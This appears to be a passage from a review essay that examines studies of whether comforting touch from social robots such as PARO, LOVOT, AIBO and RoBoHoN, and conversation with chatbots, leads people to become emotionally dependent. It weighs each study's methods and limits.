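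On a scale from 0 to 10, the PARO group's ratings for strong pain averaged 5.1 at first, 4.1 with PARO nearby and 3.1 while touching it. Some of this drop came from repeating the test, because the control group's ratings also fell without any robot, from 5.7 to 4.3 and then 4.8, an average drop of about 1.2 points. The PARO group's ratings fell by 1.0 point with PARO nearby and by 2.0 with touch. Touching PARO therefore seems to have reduced pain by about one point more than repeating the test did, while its presence alone seems to have had no effect. Touch may have worked partly by distracting people, since stroking a robot takes more attention than looking at one.

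Oxytocin in saliva fell from 29.0 to 23.1 picograms per millilitre in the PARO group and hardly changed in the control group. Geva and colleagues did not expect the fall and suggest that arriving in an unfamiliar laboratory had raised participants' oxytocin as part of a stress response, and that PARO then calmed them. That is possible, but Block predicted that a comforting hug would raise oxytocin. If either a rise or a fall can count as a sign of comfort, researchers cannot use oxytocin to tell whether a robot has comforted anyone.

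At the end, participants rated how much they would like to meet PARO again. Ratings were higher among people with lower oxytocin (a correlation of −0.46) and people whose strong pain had fallen more while they touched the robot (an absolute correlation of 0.37). Taken separately, oxytocin could account for about 21% of the variance in ratings and pain relief for about 14%.

*Interaction Matters* (Geva, Hermoni and Levy-Tzedek, 2022) found a similar link in a second experiment with 60 people, half of whom touched PARO while it was switched on and half while it was off. In the group with the active robot, people whose mild pain dropped more also tended to be keener to meet it again (a correlation of 0.5). Mild pain fell by 2.2 points in the half of this group that was keener to meet the robot again and by only 0.3 in the other half. The keener half had also started with somewhat more pain (3.0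 against 1.9), perhaps by chance, so it had more room to improve.

Two experiments with PARO tested something close to the claim that people who get more relief become more dependent. Most experiments in this field compare group averages, but these two measured each person's pain with and without PARO and compared the difference with that person's wish for more contact. The theory of relief learning predicts that people who get more relief will want more contact. There is also anecdotal support from HuggieBot. Block told heise that some participants came back later and wanted another hug.

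But wanting to meet a robot again is not the same as depending on it. Geva and colleagues put the question to participants within minutes of the last test, when they had known PARO for less than an hour. The study did not test whether participants would miss the robot if it were taken away for a week, whether they would accept an identical PARO or a cat in its place, or whether they had stopped turning to friends.

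The direction of the link is also uncertain. People who took to PARO may have rated their pain lower because they were enjoying themselves. The correlation with oxytocin is even harder to interpret because it is based on the level at the end of the experiment, not on how far it fell. Participants who later felt able to communicate with PARO already had lower oxytocin than the others before they met the robot. Low oxytocin may therefore be a characteristic of people who take to robots easily rather than a sign that the robot relieved them.

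The first of these experiments would still make a good opening session for a study that gave people a PARO to live with and followed them for months.

### Whether touch has to seem social

A robot might calm people because it seems like company, or only because it is warm and soft, in which case a heated cushion could replace it. Experiments that compare a robot or an animal with a similar lifeless object help show which explanation is more likely.

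Ren and Belpaeme (2024), in *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour*, compared the robot Nao with a plastic box. In the first of two experiments, 38 people played a computer game in which each click inflated a balloon and earned a cent, until the balloon burst and they lost what they had earned on it. They played in four conditions: alone; with Nao encouraging them to take more risk; with Nao also inviting handshakes, high fives and pats on its head; and with Nao on their lap. A stress index based on their heartbeats averaged 0.47 with the brief touches, against 0.66 when the robot only talked and 0.69 when they played alone. It was also 0.69 with the robot on their lap, so more contact did not make them calmer. A hard robot that weighs over five kilograms is probably not very pleasant to hold.

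In the second experiment, 36 other people touched a box with the same surface texture as Nao when prompted on a screen. This had no effect on their stress or risk-taking, and Ren and Belpaeme conclude that touching a humanoid robot works because it is social. They may be right, but the box lacked Nao's voice, face and movements, and tapping a box is different from shaking a hand. The version with handshakes and high fives also lasted about 15 minutes on average, while the others lasted 6 to 10, so people had longer to settle down. A fairer test would keep the talking robot in the room and have people touch either the robot or the box.

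In their first experiment, people took more risks when they touched Nao than when it only talked to them, even when they had it on their lap and were no calmer. Touching a robot can apparently make people more inclined to follow its suggestions without relieving their stress.

A switched-off robot has the same shape and fur as an active one, which makes it a closer comparison. In the second experiment by Geva and colleagues, mild pain fell by 1.3 points in people who touched an active PARO and by 0.2 in people who touched an inactive one. The experimenters had not told the inactive group that PARO was a robot. Strong pain fell by about the same amount in both groups. A soft toy may be enough when pain is strong, but the experiment had no group without PARO, and the earlier experiment had shown that ratings of strong pain drop when people simply repeat the test. People's ratings of their own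 stress fell from 2.9 to 1.8 with the active robot and from 2.5 to 2.3 with the inactive one. Geva and colleagues conclude that the active robot reduces stress more, but the difference between the two changes was not statistically significant.

Eckstein and colleagues describe a similar comparison using the Haptic Creature, a furry robot that can imitate breathing. Thirty-eight people stroked it on their lap. Their heart rate and breathing were slower, and they felt less anxious, when it "breathed" than when it lay still. But their hearts beat faster with the robot, breathing or still, than when they had been sitting alone. Whether the breathing robot seems calming or exciting may therefore depend on whether it is compared with the still robot or with sitting alone.

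Research on animals suggests more clearly that being alive, or seeming alive, matters. In an experiment summarized by Geva and colleagues, people stroked a rabbit, a turtle, a toy rabbit or a toy turtle after a stressful situation. Stroking the living animals reduced anxiety, even in people who were not especially fond of animals, but stroking the toys did not. The turtle worked about as well as the rabbit, so softness was not essential. In another experiment, people who stroked a dog after a stressful task had less anxiety and a lower heart rate than people who stroked a toy dog.

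In 2012, Andrea Beetz and colleagues added a person to this comparison. They gave stressed children the company of a real dog, a friendly adult or a toy dog, and cortisol was lowest in the children with the real dog. Being alive might explain a dog's advantage over a toy, but it can't explain its advantage over a friendly person. The children may have seen an unfamiliar adult as one more person judging them, which a dog would not do. A robot might share this advantage, and Kitt and colleagues expected PARO to help for much the same reason, but it did not.

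Kitt and colleagues also note that in three earlier experiments, including one by Beetz, dogs reduced stress most in the children who interacted with them in the friendliest way, whereas the amount of contact with PARO made no difference. Dogs do not reliably calm people either. In an experiment with 36 people that Eckstein and colleagues review, those who had a dog on their lap while they prepared and gave a speech had the same blood pressure, heart rate and anxiety as those without one. Perhaps an animal helps more once the stress is over, as PARO seemed to in 2018, although this would not explain why dogs helped children during a test.

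Machines that do not resemble companions have had mixed results. Twenty-three students lay in a padded device that could press on their bodies for 15 minutes, and their anxiety and heart rate were about the same whether or not it pressed. When 40 students described how a stronger squeeze machine felt, 45% used words such as "relaxing", but this is weak evidence because there was no comparison. In another experiment, a robotic arm stroked people's forearms with a brush for about 35 minutes, and their cortisol fell. It also fell in people who felt only a vibration, so lying still for half an hour may have been enough to lower it.

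Eckstein and colleagues conclude from their review that touch from machines and objects has little or no calming effect. The later experiments with PARO and Nao give little reason to expect a much larger average effect, but a few people could still get a great deal of relief even if the average is small. The drop in pain varied widely between people in both experiments by Geva and colleagues. Some of this variation was probably noise, since people rarely give the same heat the same rating twice. Researchers would have to test each person with the robot several times to find out whether some people consistently benefit more than others. If nobody does, differences in relief cannot explain why only some owners become dependent.

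## Living with robots that can be held

Dependence on a robot takes more than an hour to develop, so researchers have to study people who meet the same robot repeatedly to find out whether those it soothes are also the ones who later struggle without it. They have tested owners, lent robots to families and to older people living alone, and placed robots in care homes and on a hospital ward. Most of these studies measured either relief or something like dependence, but a study of LOVOT owners measured both.

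### LOVOT owners and women without one

Imamura, Gozu and colleagues (2023), in *Higher oxytocin concentrations occur in subjects who build affiliative relationships*, tested 24 women who had lived with a LOVOT for more than two months (average age 37) and 23 who had no experience of one (average age 36). Each woman gave saliva and urine samples, filled in questionnaires and then spent 15 minutes with a LOVOT in a room furnished like a home. Owners brought their own robot, and the researchers provided one for the other women. The researchers chose 15 minutes because people in a preliminary study had become bored after 20. Each woman gave saliva again half an hour after the session.

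The table shows the group averages. Higher scores mean more anxiety, more loneliness and stronger attachment.

| Measure | Owners | Non-owners | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in cortisol | 37.5% | 17.1% | Significant |
| Cortisol before (µg/dL) | 0.20 | 0.16 | Not significant |
| Cortisol after (µg/dL) | 0.11 | 0.13 | Not significant |
| Anxiety before | 42.5 | 35.1 | Significant |
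| Anxiety after | 39.6 | 34.2 | Significant |
| Time stroking LOVOT | 358 s | 348 s | Not significant |
| Time hugging LOVOT | 40 s | 5 s | Significant |
| Dependent attachment | 12.1 | 10.1 | Significant |
| Loneliness | 41.1 | 35.4 | Not significant |
| Oxytocin in morning urine (pg/mL, corrected for dilution) | 2,289 | 1,051 | Significant |

Cortisol fell in both groups, but by a larger percentage in the owners, who also scored higher on dependent attachment. One would expect this pattern if relief led to something like dependence. But these are group averages, and the article does not report whether the owners whose cortisol fell most also had the highest attachment scores.

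The attachment score is also only loosely related to emotional dependence. It comes from a questionnaire about companion animals and covers extreme intimacy with a pet and dependence on it. The non-owners had no LOVOT, so their scores cannot measure attachment to one, and the owners may already have been people who become devoted to pets. The groups differed by about half a standard deviation, with a P value of 0.039, but attachment was one of eleven characteristics that Imamura and colleagues compared. Even if the groups did not really differ on any of them, eleven independent comparisons would have about a 43% chance of producing at least one significant result.

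The study provides little evidence that touch caused the relief. Owners hugged their robots nearly eight times as long as non-owners did, but the fall in cortisol did not correlate with hugging. Both groups spent about six of the 15 minutes stroking the robot, so stroking cannot explain why owners' cortisol fell further. Touch may still have helped, however. With only 24 owners, a correlation would have to be about 0.4 or stronger to reach significance, and a brief hug might soothe as well as a long one.

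*Nonverbal AI-Based Communication Robot for Staff in Disaster-Affected Care Facilities* hypothesizes that LOVOT comforts people simply by being present, and might therefore soothe care workers better than a robot seal they have to handle.

### Other reasons for the larger fall in owners

The LOVOT owners arrived at the test more anxious and in a worse mood than the other women, and they reported more mental fatigue. Imamura and colleagues suggest that being apart from their robots before the session had made the owners more stressed. If so, this would be separation distress, a sign of dependence. But anxious, tired people may be more likely to buy a comforting robot. Nobody tested the owners before they bought their robots, so the study cannot distinguish these explanations.

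A high starting level also leaves more room to fall. The owners' cortisol began 0.04 µg/dL above the non-owners' and ended 0.02 below, so about two-thirds of the difference between the two groups' declines comes from the owners' higher starting level. If the journey or the unfamiliar building had temporarily raised some women's cortisol, it would have come down again whether or not they met a robot.

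Cortisol also declines through the day, and more than an hour passed between the two saliva samples. Imamura and colleagues checked for this in the non-owners, whose cortisol did not change without a LOVOT but fell after 15 minutes with one. This makes it less likely that the time of day explains the fall in that group. They did not run this check on the owners, so nobody knows how far the owners' cortisol would have fallen without the robot. The check also compared LOVOT only with having no robot, and a cat or a warm cushion might have worked as well.

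Owners had more than twice as much oxytocin in their morning urine as non-owners, which is the finding in the paper's title. Fifteen minutes with LOVOT did not raise oxytocin in either group, so Imamura and colleagues propose that living with the robot raises the resting level over time. They acknowledge that they have no measurements from before the owners bought their robots, and that women with high oxytocin may simply like living with a LOVOT. Owners' resting levels were also unrelated to how long they interacted with the robot. The gap between the groups is about three standard deviations, far larger than most differences psychologists find between groups of people, so it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

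Some of the authors worked for LOVOT's maker, GROOVE X, and others for the cosmetics company Shiseido, whose research centre hosted the study. These ties are a reason for caution because recruitment and interpretation left room for judgement. Participants also knew in advance that they would meet a robot, which may have attracted people who like robots. However, the three researchers who timed the hugs from video did not know which women were owners.

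### Dogs and robot dogs

Comparing owners with other people always leaves doubts about what the owners were like beforehand. Klumpe, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Social bonding between humans, animals, and robots*, avoided this problem by pairing every participant with both a robot and a dog. Nineteen female students at Auburn University in Alabama had 12 sessions with an AIBO in one month and 12 with a Labrador in another, in random order. In each session they petted their partner, played with it and practised commands. The students named their AIBOs and chose the colour of their eyes. Before a robot met a new student, the researchers erased what it had learned.

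Klumpe and colleagues measured oxytocin in urine before and after the first, sixth and twelfth sessions. Over the month, the change in oxytocin during a session trended upward with the dogs and downward with the AIBOs. The difference between these trends was statistically significant, but the difference at any single session was not. It was closest to significance at the last session (P = 0.064), in a comparison of only eight women.

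After each month, the students filled in an adapted questionnaire on attachment to pets. In a direct comparison, they were about one standard deviation more attached to the dogs, though the fuller statistical model found no significant difference. In 79% of answers to a separate question, they said a companion robot could not be as good as a dog.

After a month of regular contact, AIBO evidently still did not compare with a dog, but the test was demanding. All but one of the students had owned a dog, and the sessions consisted of activities that dogs do well. AIBO has a smooth, hard surface, and Klumpe and colleagues suggest that fur and simulated body heat would make it more lifelike. The students also saw the robot three times a week in a laboratory stall, whereas LOVOT owners can pick up their robots at any time.

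In an earlier study that Imamura and colleagues cite, by contrast, nursing-home residents felt less lonely after eight weeks with a robot dog and were as attached to it as to a living dog. People who cannot keep a dog may well expect less of a robot than students who grew up with a dog.

The fall in oxytocin is hard to interpret. Klumpe and colleagues see it as a sign of weaker bonding, but Geva and colleagues saw a similar fall in people who had touched PARO as a sign that the robot had calmed them. Klumpe and colleagues measured neither stress nor dependence, so their results cannot show which interpretation is right. The results do show why the owners Imamura studied need to be compared over time. Oxytocin showed no sign of building up when researchers assigned the robot instead of letting people choose it.

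### Turning to a robot for comfort

Khan and Blagrove describe an experiment in which Nozawa and colleagues (2026) studied whether children turn to a robot when they are distressed. Families had a robot at home for seven days. The researchers then staged a separation and reunion, much as in Ainsworth's Strange Situation, and recorded the children's heart activity and how long they touched the robot. The children touched it more during the separation.

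Of the studies in Khan and Blagrove's review, this one comes closest to showing that a robot is a safe haven, because the children sought contact under stress without an experimenter telling them to. It is also one of the few studies to record a bodily response and comfort-seeking in the same people. But a child left without company may play with whatever is at hand. Nozawa and colleagues compared children with and without a robot, and never offered a second, identical robot. The children might have held any robot or soft toy just as tightly, in which case the experiment shows that they wanted comfort, but not that they had a tie to this robot. A week is also very little time for a lasting tie to form.

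Some owners worry about losing a robot because they feel they are looking after it. *Improving the Social Well-Being of Single Older Adults* reports interviews with five older people who had used a LOVOT. Three compared it to a grandchild. One called herself its grandmother, in Malay, and worried that she might drop it or that people would take it away. Another noticed that the robot came to her sofa after dinner and seemed to want her to carry it, so she put it on her lap and petted it. These accounts suggest that people may hold a robot to comfort it as much as to comfort themselves. If so, an owner could miss the robot badly even if it had never relieved much of her stress.

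Care homes are a good place to study repeated touch because residents can meet the same robot for months. In a study that Khan and Blagrove review, Wada and Shibata placed two PARO robots in a care house. Over the first month, residents interacted more with one another and the stress hormones in their urine improved. The study had no control group, so these changes may have come from the robots' novelty or the attention that came with them.

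Moyle and colleagues later added the missing control in a cluster-randomized trial, which randomly assigns groups of people, rather than individuals, to treatments. Some residents received PARO, some received a PARO with its robotic functions disabled, and others had their usual care. This let the researchers separate the effect of what the robot does from the effect of having something furry to hold. They measured engagement, mood, agitation and quality of life, but not stress hormones, which the earlier study had measured without this control. Neither study shows whether any resident came to rely on a particular PARO, because residents shared the robots and the results are group averages.

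A hospital study has a similar gap. *Impact of a Social Robot on Hospitalized Children* (Iwai, Matsumaru and colleagues, 2026) describes two LOVOTs that spent ten months in a playroom at a Japanese hospital. Caregivers rated the change in children's stress and anxiety at 4.2 on a scale where 3 meant no change and 5 meant much better. They gave these ratings only after the robots had arrived, and fewer than one in five of the estimated playroom users filled in the form, so people who liked the robots may have been more likely to respond. About 69% of the children stayed for a week or less, which would leave little time to become dependent, and nobody asked them how they felt about leaving the robots.

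In *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, Baisch and Kolling (2026) found that longer use of Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur, was associated with lower acceptance of it, especially among lonely people. They suggest that spending time with an artificial companion may make people more aware of their loneliness. This is an exception to the idea that loneliness makes people cling to robots. It may also mean that the lonely people who keep using a robot for months are those who happened to like it, while the others stopped.

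### When researchers take the robot away

If someone depends on a robot, taking it away should leave them worse off than they were before they had it. Very few researchers have tested this. In *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults*, Yamazaki and colleagues (2023) lent RoBoHoN, a talking humanoid made by Sharp that is less than 20 centimetres tall, to 13 people in Japan. The participants were 83 on average, nearly all lived alone in their own homes, and they kept the robot for one to four months. The robot sat on a stand, and people mostly described missing its conversation, so the study concerns the loss of a companion more than the loss of touch.

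On the day the researchers removed the robot, participants rated their loneliness at an average of 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5. Two months later the average was 2.8. Yet ten of the 13 said the robot's absence had made them feel lonely for a week or less, and only three said it had for a month or more. Those three cannot account for the whole increase, because the average would have risen by only 0.9 even if each had gone from 1 to 5.

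Both sets of answers could be accurate, because people may have stopped missing the robot after a few days and still been lonelier than when they had it. Yamazaki and colleagues did not report how lonely people were before the robot arrived, so the rise in loneliness may only have returned them to their earlier level. In that case they had lost something that helped them, as people do when a good neighbour moves away. Only loneliness above that earlier level would suggest that having the robot had made them less able to cope alone.

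One participant comes closer to dependence. An 83-year-old woman in a nursing home had screamed and yelled daily before she got the robot. According to her caregiver, talking to it had quietened her, and after it left she screamed more and more often, especially at night. More than two months later she still felt lonely. The caregiver did not want to bring the robot back if it would be taken away again. It is unclear whether the woman was worse than before the robot came or only worse than while she had it.

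Another woman still thought about the robot roughly seven times a day. She had met a robot dog at her day-care centre but preferred RoBoHoN because it could speak. If she missed conversation, something soft to stroke would not have replaced it.

Memories of the robot comforted some people. One participant with little appetite managed to eat by imagining that RoBoHoN was watching, which resembles the way people calm themselves by imagining a partner's touch. Nobody regretted having had the robot, and people still felt about as close to it after two months as on the day it left (4.6 and 4.7 out of 5). At least most of the group felt close to the robot and also adjusted to its absence fairly quickly.

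The study probably underestimates how hard losing the robot can be. Yamazaki and colleagues excluded three other people who bought their own RoBoHoN when the researchers came to collect the borrowed one, because they never had to go without it. These three may have been among the most dependent, or they may just have liked the robot and been able to afford it. Either way, without them the sample leans toward people who were willing to let it go.

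In *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who had already used Qrobot, a commercial social robot. They randomly assigned some children to keep the robot at home for eight weeks and others to go without it, which makes it easier to tell what its absence caused. The children who kept the robot became less anxious. Those who lost it improved more in their motivation to be with other people, in understanding emotions and in showing empathy toward caregivers and other children. In interviews, guardians described children turning toward people once the robot was gone, while children who still had it tended to concentrate on the robot.

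Of the studies in which a robot was taken away, this one gives the best reason to worry that a comforting robot might displace human company, because the same robot that eased anxiety was also associated with slower social progress. However, Meng and colleagues did not record how the children spent their time, and they note that caregivers may have done more with a child who no longer had a robot. The results are also group averages, so they do not show whether the children the robot calmed most were the ones who turned to people least. The trial varied access to the robot, not touch, so it cannot show whether holding a robot makes a difference.

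### Repairing a robot instead of replacing it

After Sony withdrew support for AIBO in 2014, some owners paid for repairs instead of adopting a working replacement. They evidently thought that even an identical robot would not do just as well, so losing their own would matter more. Khan and Blagrove's account of these owners draws on Knox and Watanabe's interviews with owners and a repair firm. Khan and Blagrove also mention a questionnaire developed with owners of the current AIBO, in which being irreplaceable emerged as one of five main themes.

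The repairs are good evidence that some people care about a particular robot, because owners paid for them without being asked to prove anything. But the current AIBO did not come out until 2018, so an owner whose robot failed in 2015 could only repair it, find another old one or go without. People who would happily have accepted a replacement had no reason to contact a repair firm, so interviews with its customers cannot show how common it was to prefer one's own robot. The repairs also don't show that the robots relieved anyone's stress, since an owner might keep an AIBO for its sentimental value, as people keep a late father's watch.

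People can come to prefer one particular machine without any soothing touch. Khan and Blagrove cite Carpenter's interviews with military bomb-disposal operators, who gave their robots names and personalities and were distressed when one was destroyed. Some refused an identical replacement and wanted their own robot repaired. Bomb-disposal robots are not warm or cuddly, so the operators' loyalty must have come from something else, perhaps from the dangers they had been through with the robots. If people are also loyal to soft robots, the softness is not necessarily the cause.

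Long ownership is weaker evidence of a tie. In a follow-up that Khan and Blagrove describe, Zhao and McEwen contacted 19 families four years after a six-month study with a home robot, and 18 still had the same robot. People kept the robots well after the novelty had worn off, but none of the families had to do without theirs, so it is unknown how much they would have minded. Affectionate language is even weaker evidence, since people also name their robot vacuum cleaners and rearrange their homes around them.

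The robots' own activity records could help, because they do not depend on what owners say. Takada and colleagues used such records to build an index of each owner's attachment, based on how they held the robot and called its name. The index is useful for tracking behaviour over months, but using it to test whether touch leads to attachment would be circular, because holding is already part of the index.

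### Relief and ties in separate studies

Khan and Blagrove applied their four questions about ties to a sample of published papers and found that many claimed more than their methods could support. Seven of the studies used words such as "bonding" or "social bonds" but contained no relationship to classify. One of these asked 16 people whether they felt a bond with a robot after two speeches of less than three minutes each. Short studies are common in this field. Of 30 studies in a review by Mitchell and Jeon, 16 lasted less than a day and only five lasted two months or more.

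Among the longer studies, the best physiological evidence comes from Imamura's LOVOT owners, Nozawa's families and the care house with two PAROs. All three suggest that a robot affected people's bodies, but none shows that the effect depended on one particular robot. The best evidence of attachment comes from different studies, which covered the bomb-disposal operators, the families who kept their robots for four years, and users who grieved when a company discontinued or altered their AI companion. None of those studies measured whether the machine calmed people physically. Khan and Blagrove conclude that no published study has shown both a selective preference and a bodily effect for the same person and robot.

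They did not search the literature systematically, so they may have missed a study that did both. They also required a selective preference, which is a stricter criterion than the question of dependence needs. But the gap remains even with looser criteria. Yamazaki and colleagues followed people after they lost a robot but had not measured how much the robot relieved their stress. Klumpe and colleagues measured attachment after a month but did not measure relief. Imamura and colleagues came closest, with a measure of relief and a rough measure of dependence in the same women on the same day.

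Researchers could add the missing measurements without much difficulty. They could repeat Imamura's session with women who own a LOVOT, having each meet her own robot on one day, an identical one on another and no robot on a third. They could then ask the women to lend out their robots for two weeks. If the women who had calmed down most with their own LOVOT slept worst without it, researchers would finally have found relief and dependence in the same people. To find out which came first, they would have to begin the study before the women bought their robots.

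## Dependence on conversational AI without touch

A chatbot has no body, so any dependence on it must come from conversation. This makes chatbots a useful baseline for machines that people can hold. If a talking plush toy makes its owner dependent, a chatbot might have done the same, and only the difference between the two would be an effect of touch. Chatbot studies have had many more participants than robot studies and have lasted up to a year. One trial randomly varied whether people typed or heard a voice, which helps show whether a richer sensory channel makes people more dependent.

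### A month of typing or talking

Cathy Mengying Fang of the MIT Media Lab ran that trial with colleagues at MIT and OpenAI. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, combining three ways of communicating with three kinds of conversation. Participants typed, talked to a neutral voice or talked to a more expressive, engaging voice. Some received a personal topic to discuss each day, some received a non-personal topic, and the rest could talk about anything. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) later analysed another outcome of the trial in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They report that 2,539 people enrolled and 981 remained in the final analysis.

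Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, socializing with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of AI. Neither how people communicated with the AI nor the kind of conversation they had significantly affected any of the four. After a month, people who had talked to an AI with an engaging voice were not reliably more dependent than people who had typed.

With about 327 people using each way of communicating, the trial had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between two groups. A large effect of voice is therefore unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a small one. Five minutes a day is also much less than the hours some people spend with a companion app. About 70% of participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, so some may have spent part of the month getting used to it.

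The first version of the paper, from March 2025, reported that voice chatbots initially seemed better than text at reducing loneliness and dependence, but that this advantage shrank among heavy users. The later version reports no significant effects of the conditions, so the trial is not good evidence that voice either protects people or harms them.

It also cannot show how much dependence a month of ChatGPT produces, because every participant used ChatGPT. If all nine groups had become more dependent by the same amount, comparing them would have shown no difference. De Freitas points out the same limitation.

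### Why heavier use does not show cause

Participants could choose to talk to ChatGPT for longer than five minutes. In every condition, those who used it more tended to be lonelier, socialize less, depend more on the chatbot and report more problematic use.

Nobody assigned people to use ChatGPT heavily, so heavy use may not have caused the harm. Suppose one participant's marriage breaks down in the second week. Because of the breakup, she talks to the chatbot for an hour every night, sees fewer friends and ends the month lonelier. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not remove this problem, because her marriage was still intact when she filled in the first questionnaire.

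Dependence on a chatbot could also cause heavy use, rather than result from it. To measure the effects of heavy use, researchers would have to assign people different amounts of it, such as five or 45 minutes of conversation a day. That raises an ethical problem if they expect the longer conversations to harm people. They could avoid it by recruiting heavy users and asking a random half to cut down.

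### Confiding in AI after a month of practice

The same trial did find an effect on whom people said they would confide in. Before and after the 28 days, participants answered separate questions about whether they would choose AI and whether they would choose a human to talk about personal issues, so they could say yes to both. Shi and colleagues report the following percentages.

| Assigned conversation | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
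|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

Shi and colleagues compared randomly assigned groups and found that talking to ChatGPT every day about non-personal topics left people's preferences almost unchanged. Interest in confiding in AI rose only among people who had talked about personal matters or chosen their own topics. Random assignment makes these results better evidence of cause than the link between heavy use and loneliness.

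However, 31.6% of the personal group would have chosen AI even before the first conversation, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. Random assignment would seldom produce such a gap in groups of this size. One possible explanation is that people who disliked confiding in a machine were more likely to drop out if they had to do it every day. Shi and colleagues adjusted for people's initial preference, but those who stayed may also have been more open to changing their minds.

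People were also more likely to prefer AI at the end if their chatbot more often validated their feelings, expressed affection or showed empathy, or if they shared more problems and asked for more support. These associations don't show that the chatbot's replies caused the shift, because users who share more problems get more sympathy in reply.

Willingness to confide in AI is not emotional dependence. After the trial, three-quarters of participants would still have chosen a human, and many would have chosen either. But if people come to depend on chatbots gradually, confiding in AI as well as in humans may be an early step.

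### Five minutes with a person

Shi and colleagues also ran two laboratory experiments, with 944 people in the final analysis. Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to chat by text with one or the other for five minutes. One experiment used GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6.

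People rated the AI above the human only if they had asked for AI. A language model rated the AI's replies in the transcripts as equally empathetic whether or not people had wanted an AI, so the difference seems to lie in how people received them. Some of the comfort people get from a chatbot may therefore depend on wanting comfort from a chatbot. Studies of volunteers who already use companion apps probably overestimate how much those apps would soothe other people.

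Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues conclude that such choices are path-dependent, meaning that people tend to return to the source they used last. Before the conversation, about 68% of the people assigned to an AI and 62% of those assigned to a human had preferred AI. Talking to an AI therefore raised the preference for AI by only two or three percentage points, while talking to a person lowered it by about 17.

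Relief learning helps explain this, since people adjust their expectations after each experience of comfort. Participants found human strangers much less judgemental than they had expected. They also found the AI more supportive than they had expected, and their opinion of it rose even if they had asked for a human. However, people who had asked for a human received less emotional support from the strangers than they had hoped for.

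The human in these experiments was a stranger recruited online, and the participants only said what they would do. Still, if five minutes with a stranger can make people more willing to confide in humans, a preference for AI after a few weeks of use may be fairly easy to reverse. This may not be true for someone who has talked to the same companion every night for two years.

### Relief that wears off

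Chatbots relieve loneliness for a while. In experiments by De Freitas and his colleagues, talking to an AI companion reduced loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal did, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. People felt better mainly because they felt heard. People who used a companion daily for a week got relief each day, but the relief did not build up from one session to the next.

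This pattern could keep people coming back. If a conversation reduced loneliness permanently, users would need fewer of them over time. If it helps only for the evening, they are just as lonely the next day and have learned that another conversation will help. But many harmless things wear off too, as a meal does, so temporary relief alone does not show dependence. As with the robots that researchers lent to older people and then took back, only loneliness above its original level would point to dependence.

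Other chatbot trials have had mixed results. In one that De Freitas reviews, people's loneliness fell more when they texted a randomly chosen peer every day than when they texted an AI companion. He cautions that the human pairs had met briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may have had no memory of earlier conversations. In another trial, college students who used a wellness companion for six weeks had better well-being and felt more connected to their university than students without it. This suggests that the companion did not displace other people.

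Neither these trials nor the robot studies tested whether the people who got the most relief later became the most dependent. The trials' size makes this easier to test. A week-long experiment already produces a daily relief score for each person, and researchers could add a questionnaire on dependence at the start and again six months later.

### Imagining a chatbot in the room

Voice adds sound to a conversation, and augmented reality adds an image of the companion to the view through a phone camera, so it can appear to sit on the user's sofa. Petrova (2026), in *Emotionally intelligent AI chatbots improve mental health but destroy real-world social ties*, reports on research into such companions by Shaphali Gupta, Sumit Saxena and Sonia Kataria, published in *Psychology & Marketing*.

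In the first experiment, 167 college students imagined that they were lonely and needed to chat with a digital friend. Half read about a chatbot that responded with empathy, and half about a more generic one. Those who read about the empathetic chatbot expected to feel better but less connected to other people. In the second experiment, 350 other students imagined either texting the chatbot or seeing it beside them through augmented reality. Those who imagined an empathetic companion in the room expected to feel closer to it, and expected both a bigger boost to their mood and a bigger loss of social connection.

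This is what we would expect if a richer sensory experience made people more dependent, but the experiments only show what students think would happen. The students didn't chat with anything or see an avatar in their room, and people predict this sort of thing poorly. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, those who asked for a human overestimated the support they would get, and most people underestimated the AI.

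The only evidence of real use in this research comes from comments that Gupta and colleagues collected on YouTube, Trustpilot and a Reddit community for Replika users. Some people wrote that they had begun to neglect friends because the chatbot was easier company. The comments show that this happens to some users, but not how often, and they do not compare augmented reality with text.

In the trial by Fang and colleagues, people actually used a richer channel for a month, and it made no detectable difference to dependence. That trial deserves much more weight than the imagined scenarios. Researchers can learn little about touch from either, however, because people can see an avatar but cannot hold it, and the effects of hearing, seeing and touching a companion may differ.

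### A year with a companion

Repeated surveys of the same people can follow a relationship for longer than a trial can. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking with fictional characters, and surveyed 439 of them again an average of 12 months later. They asked how deeply the chatbot was integrated into users' daily lives, how much they used it for company, and how much they confided in it.

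Use was fairly stable. Intensive chatbot use at the start predicted use for company a year later, and early use for company predicted later intensive use. Among the 331 people who kept using chatbots, the number who described some kind of companionship rose from 173 to 217 over the year. But 108 people, about a quarter of those who answered the second survey, had stopped using Character.AI.

After accounting for other aspects of use, Zhang and colleagues found that people who confided more in the chatbot at the start were no more likely to use it intensively or for company a year later. Confiding is only a rough stand-in for relief, since people can talk about their troubles without feeling any better. Still, if relief strongly encouraged dependence, one would expect people who confided more to have become heavier users.

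People who kept up a high level of use had slightly lower well-being, and spending less time with others in person explained most of the difference. Use one standard deviation above average at the start was associated, through continued use, with later well-being about 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower. Early use did not directly predict lower well-being.

Zhang and colleagues think this is a sign that chatbots displace human company. That is plausible, but their evidence comes mostly from the second survey, which measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being at the same time. Someone who moved to a new city that year might have had fewer people to see, felt worse and turned to Character.AI for company. In addition, nearly two-thirds of the original participants did not answer the second survey, and they may have been doing better or worse than those who did.

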